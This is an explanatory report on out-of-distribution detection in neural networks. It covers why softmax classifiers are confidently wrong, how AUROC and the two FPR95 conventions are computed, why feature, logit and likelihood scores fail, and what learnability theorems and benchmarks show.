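# Out-of-distribution detection: how poorly current methods perform, and when a detector is good enough to use

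## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike the data it learned from. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a classifier for certain types of skin lesion. In a clinic, it may be given an image of a different skin condition, or one with no lesion, and it will still label the image as one of those types. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier, scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input if the score is too high. Statisticians have studied outliers for decades, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem in deep neural networks only to 2016. That year,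 *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the first standard method and the first standard tests.

### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

Most neural classifiers end in a function called the softmax. The network computes a raw output, or logit, $f_k(x)$ for each of its $K$ classes, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

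$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These always add up to one, and there is no entry for "none of these". A network trained only on cats and dogs has to divide all the probability between those two classes, even when shown an aeroplane. Li and colleagues point out that if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separated cats from dogs in training, the network labels it with high confidence, although it resembles neither. Because of the exponential, a lead of three in the logits is enough to give a probability of 95% when there are two classes. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

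One might hope that confidence at least fades as inputs get stranger. For a large family of networks it does the opposite, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network consists of units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, so the class with the steepest slope, $k^*$, pulls further and further ahead of the rest:

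$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}} \longrightarrow 1$$

The proof assumes only that no two classes have the same slopes in that region, and it is hard to imagine an ordinary trained network that violates this. Dividing all the logits by a constant "temperature", a common remedy for overconfidence, does not change the limit.

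The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they scaled up noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the median scaling factor required was 8.1. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Across four networks, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

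*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class to a network prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Their CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 80% to 26% on photographs of house numbers, but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs to CIFAR-10 but different classes.

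### From score to alarm

Detection can work even when a network has high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, because its average confidence is usually higher on familiar ones, and a detector uses that difference. In the same experiments, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of its own ten classes and 80% on house numbers.

It does so in a fixed sequence. An input arrives, and the detector computes a score from it, a single number that should be higher the less the input resembles the training data; the simplest choice is the largest softmax probability with its sign reversed. The detector compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off that somebody has chosen in advance, and a score above the threshold raises an alarm. (Many papers score familiarity instead, and flag whatever falls below the cut-off. The arithmetic is the same.)

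When the detector flags an input, the classifier can abstain, the system can block the input, or a person can take over, depending on how the system is designed. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) mentions human intervention and a more conservative fallback policy. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes self-driving cars handing control to a human in unknown scenes. Each response has a drawback, so false alarms matter as much as misses.

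### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training, such as an aeroplane shown to a cat-dog classifier, so the classifier cannot answer correctly. Under covariate shift, the class is known but its appearance has changed, as in a cartoon of a cat, a blurred photograph, or a scan from another hospital's machine, and the classifier may well still be right. Lu and colleagues reserve the term OOD for inputs outside the training classes, while Hendrycks and Gimpel ask only whether an example comes from a different distribution. This report uses the broader sense and names the kind of shift where it matters.

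OOD inputs are also divided into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has classes for automobiles and trucks but not pickup trucks, an image of a pickup truck is near-OOD and an image of a house number is far-OOD. There is no agreed line between the two, and an input that looks close to the training data to a person may not be close by the measure a detector uses.

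Anomaly detection is an older, related task: finding data points that differ markedly from the rest. Li and colleagues note that such points may come from a sparse part of the training distribution itself. If the training data are handwritten digits, a very badly written digit is an anomaly but still comes from the training distribution, while even a neatly written letter comes from outside it. Anomaly detectors also typically learn from normal examples without class labels, whereas the usual OOD setting starts from a classifier with labelled classes. Another related task, misclassification detection, is finding the classifier's errors on ID inputs. Researchers do not keep these terms strictly apart. For example, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich use "anomaly detection" in their title and test OOD detection in their experiments.

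### Twenty images and a threshold

Suppose that a digit classifier with a detector attached receives twenty images, ten of digits (ID) and ten of letters (OOD), and that the detector scores them from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented:

- Digits: 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 85
- Letters: 12, 22, 55, 65, 70, 75, 80, 88, 90, 95

With the threshold at 62, the detector flags seven letters and one digit. Its detection rate, the share of the inputs it should flag that it does flag, is 7 out of 10, or 70%. (Other names for this are true positive rate and recall.) Its false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that it flags, is 1 out of 10, or 10%. The pair of numbers, 70% caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%, is an operating point, and every threshold has its own:

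| Threshold | Letters flagged | Digits flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 62 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| 52 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 21 | 9 | 6 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 10 | 8 | 100% | 80% | 56% |

Precision, in the last column, is the share of alarms that are correct. At a threshold of 62 there are eight alarms, and seven of them are letters. Precision depends on how common letters are. If they made up one image in a hundred instead of one in two, precision at each threshold would fall, while the detection rate and the false-alarm rate would stay the same. Accuracy is an even worse measure. With one letter in a hundred images, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel set accuracy aside because of this kind of result.

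The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. When the threshold is above 95, the detector flags nothing and the curve is at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, each letter it passes moves the curve up by a tenth, and each digit moves it right by a tenth. The curve rises three steps for the letters at 95, 90 and 88, moves right for the digit at 85, rises four more steps, then moves right for the digit at 60 and up for the letter at 55. At that point, the detector catches 80% of the letters and wrongly flags 20% of the digits. The rest of the curve is almost flat because the last two letters scored lower than most of the digits. It ends at the top right corner, where the detector flags every image.

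AUROC is the area under this curve, which here is 0.80, or 80%. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ID input. In this example, pairing every letter with every digit gives 100 pairs, and the letter has the higher score in 80 of them. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 50%, and its curve follows the diagonal, so it catches 5% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 20% at a false-alarm rate of 20%.

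Because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, it can be high even when the confidence scores are badly misleading. The MNIST classifier with 91% average confidence on noise still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because its confidence on real digits was generally even higher. AUROC falls when the out-of-distribution data is more like the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the confidence of a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to detect text from other sources. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blog posts, which read more like newspaper prose.

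AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use, so papers commonly add a figure for a single operating point.

### Two figures called FPR95

The usual figure is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. What it measures depends on which class counts as positive, and researchers have never agreed on that.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich count OOD inputs as positive. They lower the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags at that threshold, which is a false-alarm rate in the everyday sense.

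*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, counts ID inputs as positive. It sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, and a "false positive" is an OOD input that also passes. Under this convention, FPR95 is a miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector fails to flag when it wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. An FPR95 of 60% means that the detector catches 40% of OOD inputs at that false-alarm rate. The convention is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

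It is easy to misread the FPR95 figures in the two papers from 2017 and 2018. Both papers tested the largest softmax probability as a baseline on networks trained on CIFAR-10, and they report almost the same FPR95, 34.7% in 2017 and 34.9% in 2018. (The networks and OOD images were different, so the similarity between the figures isn't meaningful.) In the 2017 paper, the baseline catches 65.3% of the OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, while in the 2018 paper it catches 95% at an average false-alarm rate of 34.9% across several data sets.

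One figure can't be calculated from the other, because they describe different points on the ROC curve. The twenty images can show this, with 90% in place of 95% because there are only ten of each kind. If letters are positive, catching nine of them takes a threshold of 21, which also flags six of the ten digits, so the figure is 60%. If digits are positive, passing nine of them takes a threshold of 62, which misses three of the ten letters, so the figure is 30%. If one letter's score rose from 22 to 52 and all other scores stayed the same, the first figure would drop from 60% to 20%, while the second would still be 30%.

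The choice of which class is positive can reverse a ranking. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues constructed three imaginary detectors with identical AUROCs of 84.68%. One of them has the lowest false-alarm rate, 46.34%, when each detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, but it misses the most OOD inputs, 80.14%, when each flags 5% of ID inputs. The researchers also found that some papers never state which class is positive.

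The ID-positive version has a clear advantage for someone running a detector because its threshold depends only on ID scores, which are available before deployment. By contrast, setting a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs requires a sample of inputs that nobody has foreseen.

From here on, this report treats OOD inputs as the positive class and, after checking which class the source calls positive, gives results as "catches X% at a false-alarm rate of Y%" wherever the source allows it. In this form, ODIN's headline result is that it catches 95.7% of one set of everyday photographs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, up from the baseline's 65.3%. Liang and colleagues had tuned two of its settings on held-out images from that same set, although they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues later ran ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network with one threshold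 for all the test sets. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it again caught 95.7% of the images in a set of everyday photographs, but it caught only 49.1% of house numbers, even though its AUROC on them was 89.9%.

Li and colleagues, who count ID as positive, report worse averages. Across 14 image models and several OOD sets, scores based on the classifier's logits had an average FPR95 of over 60%, meaning they caught fewer than 40% of OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the FPR95 on a second collection of sentence pairs was above 95%. The detectors therefore caught less than 5% of those pairs at the same false-alarm rate, which is no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random. However, the second collection has the same task and the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift, and a user might not want an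 alarm there.

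## Why the scores fail to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs

A detector cannot separate familiar trucks from unfamiliar dogs if both receive the same range of scores, because any threshold that accepts the trucks also accepts the dogs. The poor averages that Li and colleagues report come from overlaps like this, and the cause of the overlap depends on how the detector computes its score. Most detectors base the score on the classifier's outputs, the features the classifier computes just before those outputs, or a separate model of the training data.

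### Scores from the classifier's outputs

Researchers call the score based on the largest softmax probability MSP, for maximum softmax probability. Two close relatives, the maximum logit and the energy, use the logits directly. As before, a higher score means a less familiar input:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x), \qquad s_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k f_k(x), \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}$$

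The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a cat-dog network gives the same confidence for logits of 3 and 0 as for logits of 13 and 10. The energy also depends on the logits' overall level, and is about −3.05 in the first case and −13.05 in the second. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that this often improves the separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

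Li and colleagues argue that scores of this kind measure how uncertain the network is about which of its labels applies, not whether the input came from a different distribution, which is what a detector must determine. A network can be uncertain about a familiar input and confident about an unfamiliar one.

A network can assign low confidence to familiar inputs. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes, and a network reasonably divides its probability among them. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the 1,000, the AUROC for separating the two sets was only about 60%.

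A classifier can also give unfamiliar inputs high confidence. The same researchers trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, and its confidence covered the same range for dogs as for real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet had a similar problem with pictures of striped textures, where every output-based score did about as well as chance.

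The conceptual objection applies more to MSP than to the maximum logit or the energy, because those two scores measure more than uncertainty between labels. In the experiments, though, they failed on much the same images as MSP.

### Scores from the features

Just before the logits, a network represents each input as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, its features, written here as $e(x)$. A feature-based score measures how far these numbers lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary around those means:

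$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ puts each direction on the scale of its own normal variation, so a small deviation counts for a lot if the training data hardly vary in that direction. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It is the distance from the input's features to those of the $k$-th closest training example, $x_{(k)}$:

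$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert e(x) - e(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

Distance-based scores can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs only if the network gives them different features. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Training had never required the network to tell a cat from a dog, since anything that marks an animal is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck.

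Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error comes from missing features by training a linear classifier on labelled features from both ID and OOD images, which ordinary detectors don't have. They did this for four networks trained on ImageNet and tested the classifier on new images from the same sources. On the harder OOD sets, even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two groups. Its performance is a reasonable estimate of how well the features can separate them. But a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method.

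The ordinary Mahalanobis score fell well short of the oracle, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. For example, if the features are independent and normally distributed, and OOD inputs differ from ID inputs by four standard deviations in one feature only, that difference raises their average squared distance by 16. With 512 features, the squared distance of ID inputs has a standard deviation of about 32, so the difference is hard to detect and the AUROC is roughly 64%. With only 32 features, including the useful one, the standard deviation falls to 8 and the AUROC rises to roughly 88%.

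Li and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. They kept only the directions in which the ID and OOD features together vary most, choosing the number of directions, between 32 and 256, that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the selection used the OOD images, and the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Methods that try to discard irrelevant directions using ID data alone gave the transformers little or no improvement.

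Scaling by $\Sigma^{-1}$ can also make detection worse. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the model described the training features less and less accurately but detected ImageNet-OOD better at every step. Balachandran (2026) offers an explanation in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a preprint by an independent researcher. If unfamiliar inputs differ mainly in directions where the training data vary a lot, dividing by that variation shrinks the difference the detector needs.

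### Attempts to repair the scores

Li and colleagues combined a feature-based score with an output-based one by putting the Mahalanobis score and MSP on a common scale and adding them. This helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. It also could not help with the dogs and cats, because a network computes its logits from its features, so images with the same features get the same logits.

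Another approach is to train several networks, or to estimate a probability distribution over a network's parameters $\Theta$, and measure disagreement. Total uncertainty about the label $Y$ then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity in the data}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(Y; \Theta)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

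Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\mathcal{I}$ is mutual information. An ambiguous photograph makes every network unsure in the same way, so it adds little disagreement. Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, although unfamiliar inputs do not become rarer. In their test, a Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at detection as it was trained on more ID data. However, the classifier was a single linear layer on fixed features, and enough ID data can determine all its parameters. Larger networks can fit the same training data in many ways, so their disagreement on unfamiliar inputs need not disappear.

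**Outlier exposure** changes the classifier's training. Hendrycks and colleagues take a large auxiliary set of images that belong to none of the classes and train the network to be unsure about them. The loss has an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{aux}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};\, p(x'))\big]$$

The cross-entropy $H(\mathcal{U}; p(x'))$ is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term (0.5 for images). With MSP as the score and the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images, adding the term cut the average false-alarm rate from 34.9% to 9.5% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 63.5% to 28.2% for a network that classifies scenes.

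Training with auxiliary images could improve detection even when the test images did not resemble them. A house-number classifier exposed to everyday photographs, for instance, became better at detecting emojis. More varied auxiliary images also helped. For a CIFAR-10 network, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across thresholds, was 78.5% when the auxiliary images came from 10 classes of CIFAR-100. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and then hardly changed. When random noise replaced the real images, the network learned to recognise the noise but did no better on anything else.

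Outlier exposure may make a classifier less accurate on familiar classes. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved on most new classes but not on handwritten digits. The network also became less accurate on its own classes, and its accuracy on familiar classes with an altered appearance fell by over 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ so that the effect on accuracy was negligible. The difference may come from the training procedure, since Hendrycks and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a finished classifier, while Li and colleagues trained with outliers for 100 epochs. If a classifier needs to work on blurred photographs, it makes sense to measure its accuracy on them before adopting the method.

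A more direct way to use outliers is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unfamiliar, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The experiment used only two outlier classes, far less variety than outlier exposure normally has, so it is better evidence of how the method fails than of how often it fails.

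Larger models with more pretraining are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and they don't require anyone to choose outliers. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the maximum logit caught 15% of ImageNet-OOD images with a small network, ResNet-18, and 55% with ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Even so, the oracle's AUROC for the large model was more than 5 points short of perfect. Some of the benefit comes from pretraining on the supposedly unseen classes. In a comparison of 54 models, AUROC jumped for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the ImageNet-OOD images. Users still benefit from this if the pretraining data cover the kinds of input the model later receives.

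### Why unfamiliar images can get a higher likelihood

Generative models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, even though they are trained to estimate the probability density $p(x)$ of the training data. This makes $-\log p(x)$ an unreliable measure of unfamiliarity. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a generative model of images, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers, the AUROC was 15.8%. In about 84% of random pairs, the house number had a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photograph. Reversing the sign of the score would fix this case but worsen others, such as textures, where the AUROC would drop from 69.4% to 30.6%. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) also reports higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images, in a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits.

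This can happen even if the model is perfect. Suppose that every pixel value in the training data follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the model has learned this exactly. Now give it other data with the same mean but variance $\tau^2$. The average log-likelihood per pixel value is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

which goes up as $\tau^2$ goes down. Unfamiliar data that vary less than the training data therefore receive a higher likelihood than the training data do. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) describes such data as "sitting inside" the training data.

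Real images show a similar pattern, although their pixels are not independent draws from a normal distribution. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most common when the new data are simpler than the training data. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) measured a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. Correcting the score for complexity gave results comparable to or better than those of the best detectors at the time.

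Part of the explanation is that in high dimensions, a region where the density is high can contain almost no probability. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each were drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the density would be highest where all of them are zero, which is a uniform grey image. It would be about $e^{1536}$ times higher there than at a typical image. But the region near that point is so small that almost no image drawn from the distribution would fall in it. Nearly all of them would be at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from it.

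*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so that an unusually high likelihood is evidence that the input is OOD, just as a low one is. This test detected the OOD data in several of the hard cases. Li and colleagues reply that whether an input is typical depends on what one measures. The grey image's distance from zero is highly atypical, but its average pixel value is perfectly typical.

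Their more basic objection is that no density for the ID data is enough on its own. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, the probability that a given input is OOD is

$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

How likely an input is to be OOD depends on the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and a generative model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. An exact model of the ID data assigns low likelihood to very low values as well as very high ones, although the very low values are nearly all ID, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below zero ranks inputs from low to high, and its AUROC is 92.1%, the highest possible for these two distributions.

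Better density estimates can also reflect differences that don't matter to the user. Suppose the training data are half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, all equally common within their species. A model that captures breeds correctly makes any given dog look 100 times less likely than any given cat. That difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to detect other animals.

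Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, are another source of scores. A common method adds noise to an input, has the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. This assumes that the model will reconstruct unfamiliar images badly. Li and colleagues used the denoising loss of a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet as the score. The score detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which the model often reconstructed accurately despite never having trained on them.

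Jaziri and colleagues' method, DISC, uses more of a diffusion model's output. It compares each image with its reconstruction at many noise levels, using several measures of structural or perceived similarity, and keeps all the results. With a model trained on butterflies, a structural measure detected flipped and partly blacked-out images, while a perceptual one was more sensitive to CIFAR photographs. They report that DISC matches or beats leading detectors and can identify the type of shift, which single scores do poorly.

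They also extend a proof that any single-number score misses some shifts if different inputs can share a score. Some of those inputs can become more common and others less common without changing the distribution of scores. The same argument applies to a list of numbers unless the list identifies the input completely, so DISC misses fewer shifts but still misses some. The proof does not show that the missed shifts will occur in practice.

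### What the learnability theorems prove

These failures raise the question of whether a better method could avoid them all. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied it with the tools of learning theory. They define a domain as an ID distribution and an OOD distribution mixed in some proportion. An algorithm receives $n$ labelled ID examples, the training set $S$, and selects a detector $A(S)$ from a set $\mathcal{H}$, such as all networks of a given architecture. OOD detection is learnable for a collection of domains if one algorithm satisfies the following for every domain $D$ in it:

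$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

$R_D$ is the average loss on test inputs, so the algorithm has to approach the performance of the best detector in $\mathcal{H}$ as the training data grow, whatever the OOD distribution is.

If ID and OOD inputs can look identical, this is impossible in general. Take a digit classifier that may also receive letters. A handwritten O can be indistinguishable from a zero, so the best detector flags such inputs when letters are common and accepts them when letters are rare. The training set contains no information about how common letters are, so the algorithm cannot choose correctly in both cases. In formal terms, write $\alpha$ for the weight on OOD inputs. The loss of a fixed detector changes along a straight line as $\alpha$ varies, so a single detector can only match the best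 one throughout if the lowest achievable loss is also a straight line:

$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}_D(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}_D(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}_D(h)$$

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the lowest achievable risk may not change linearly with the share of unfamiliar inputs, as learnability requires. Since the collection of all domains includes overlapping ones, Fang and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is not learnable across that collection for any non-trivial set of detectors. Their result rules out a method that is optimal in every domain, but a detector trained on digits that mistakes the letter O for zero may still flag every X as unfamiliar.

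Fang, Li and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for domains without overlap. The result assumes that the set of detectors has limited capacity (a finite VC dimension), that for every input some detector in the set would flag it, and that there is no limit to how many inputs a detector in the set can accept as familiar. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-sized images has about 7,400 digits, so the guarantee has no practical value. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove similar results for AUROC and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

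Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on the set of detectors and also considered a weaker goal, in which the number of examples required may differ between domains. They found that a lack of overlap was still not enough. Any finite training set is compatible with many domains, and an input that lies between two training examples may be ID in one and OOD in another. Further assumptions change the answer:

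| Assumption about the ID and OOD regions | Learnable if the number of examples may vary by domain? | Learnable with one number for all domains? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| More than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded diameter |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded diameter |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
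| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | No |

If every OOD input is more than a distance $\tau$ from the ID region, a detector can accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag all others. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the region. This is the nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ and a threshold of $\tau$. In practice nobody knows $\tau$, and the number of examples needed to fill a region can grow exponentially with its dimension. The gap between near-OOD inputs and the ID region is also likely to be small or absent.

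### Where the scores work

The theorems suggest that much of the difficulty of OOD detection lies in the task itself, although Li and colleagues maintain that the task is not fundamentally difficult and that current methods measure the wrong quantity. The ideal score depends on $p_{\text{out}}$, which nobody can calculate without assuming something about future inputs. Every detector trained on ID data alone relies on such an assumption, for example that unfamiliar inputs will have unusual features or weak logits. A misspecified score can work very well when its assumption happens to be right.

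How well MSP works depends on what the classifier had to learn. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it, without outlier exposure, on a network trained on house numbers. Across nine kinds of OOD image, including photographs, emojis and letters, the average AUROC was 98.0%. When set to catch 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector wrongly flagged 6.0% of house numbers. With the same score and the two data sets swapped, a detector set to catch 95% of house numbers wrongly flagged 28.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

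The scores can also work on classes fairly close to the training data. Balachandran removed one class at a time from a collection of scanned documents, retrained the classifier and tested whether simple scores could detect the missing class. For memos, résumés, forms and scientific documents, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had AUROCs between 84.9% and 93.7%. In the same study, detection was much worse for a text classifier trained on newsgroup posts when the missing class was posts about Macintosh hardware. Every detector that used only ID data had an AUROC between 51% and 60%. A linear classifier given labelled examples of those posts reached 88.2%, so the network did respond to them differently, but a user who had not foreseen the posts would not have those examples.

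## How detectors perform when the tests become more realistic

A detector's results depend heavily on the images and classifier researchers test it with. MSP, for example, works very well on house numbers but no better than chance on striped textures. Several groups have built tests closer to real use than the early ones, and detectors have generally done worse on them.

### What goes into a benchmark

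To build a benchmark, researchers train a base classifier on an ID data set. They then mix held-out ID images with images from one or more OOD data sets, which contain other classes, and measure how well a detector separates the two groups.

The OOD images may be too easy to detect. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found that they chose data sets inconsistently. Most of the OOD sets in earlier work were far-OOD. Some were resized versions of two popular image collections, and these contain obvious artefacts, so a detector can do well by recognising the resizing.

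The ID images in a test may be too uniform. If they all come from the same source as the training data, only the OOD images will look any different from that data. A detector that reacts to every change in lighting or camera angle will then score well, even though it would raise constant false alarms in use.

Researchers may also tune a detector on the kind of OOD data they test it on. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) gave an early warning about this. Each experiment used one data set of ID images, a second of OOD images for choosing the threshold and any other settings, and a third of OOD images for the test. The third set matters because a detector can learn what is peculiar to the second. For example, a classifier trained to separate digits from photographs of animals may have learned nothing that helps it recognise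 letters as OOD.

Shafaei and colleagues repeated this for 308 combinations of data sets. The simplest images consisted of 784 numbers each and the largest of 27,648. As the images became larger and more realistic, the accuracy of the methods available in 2018 quickly approached that of random guessing. The test was stricter than an AUROC because it required choosing a threshold that still worked on new data.

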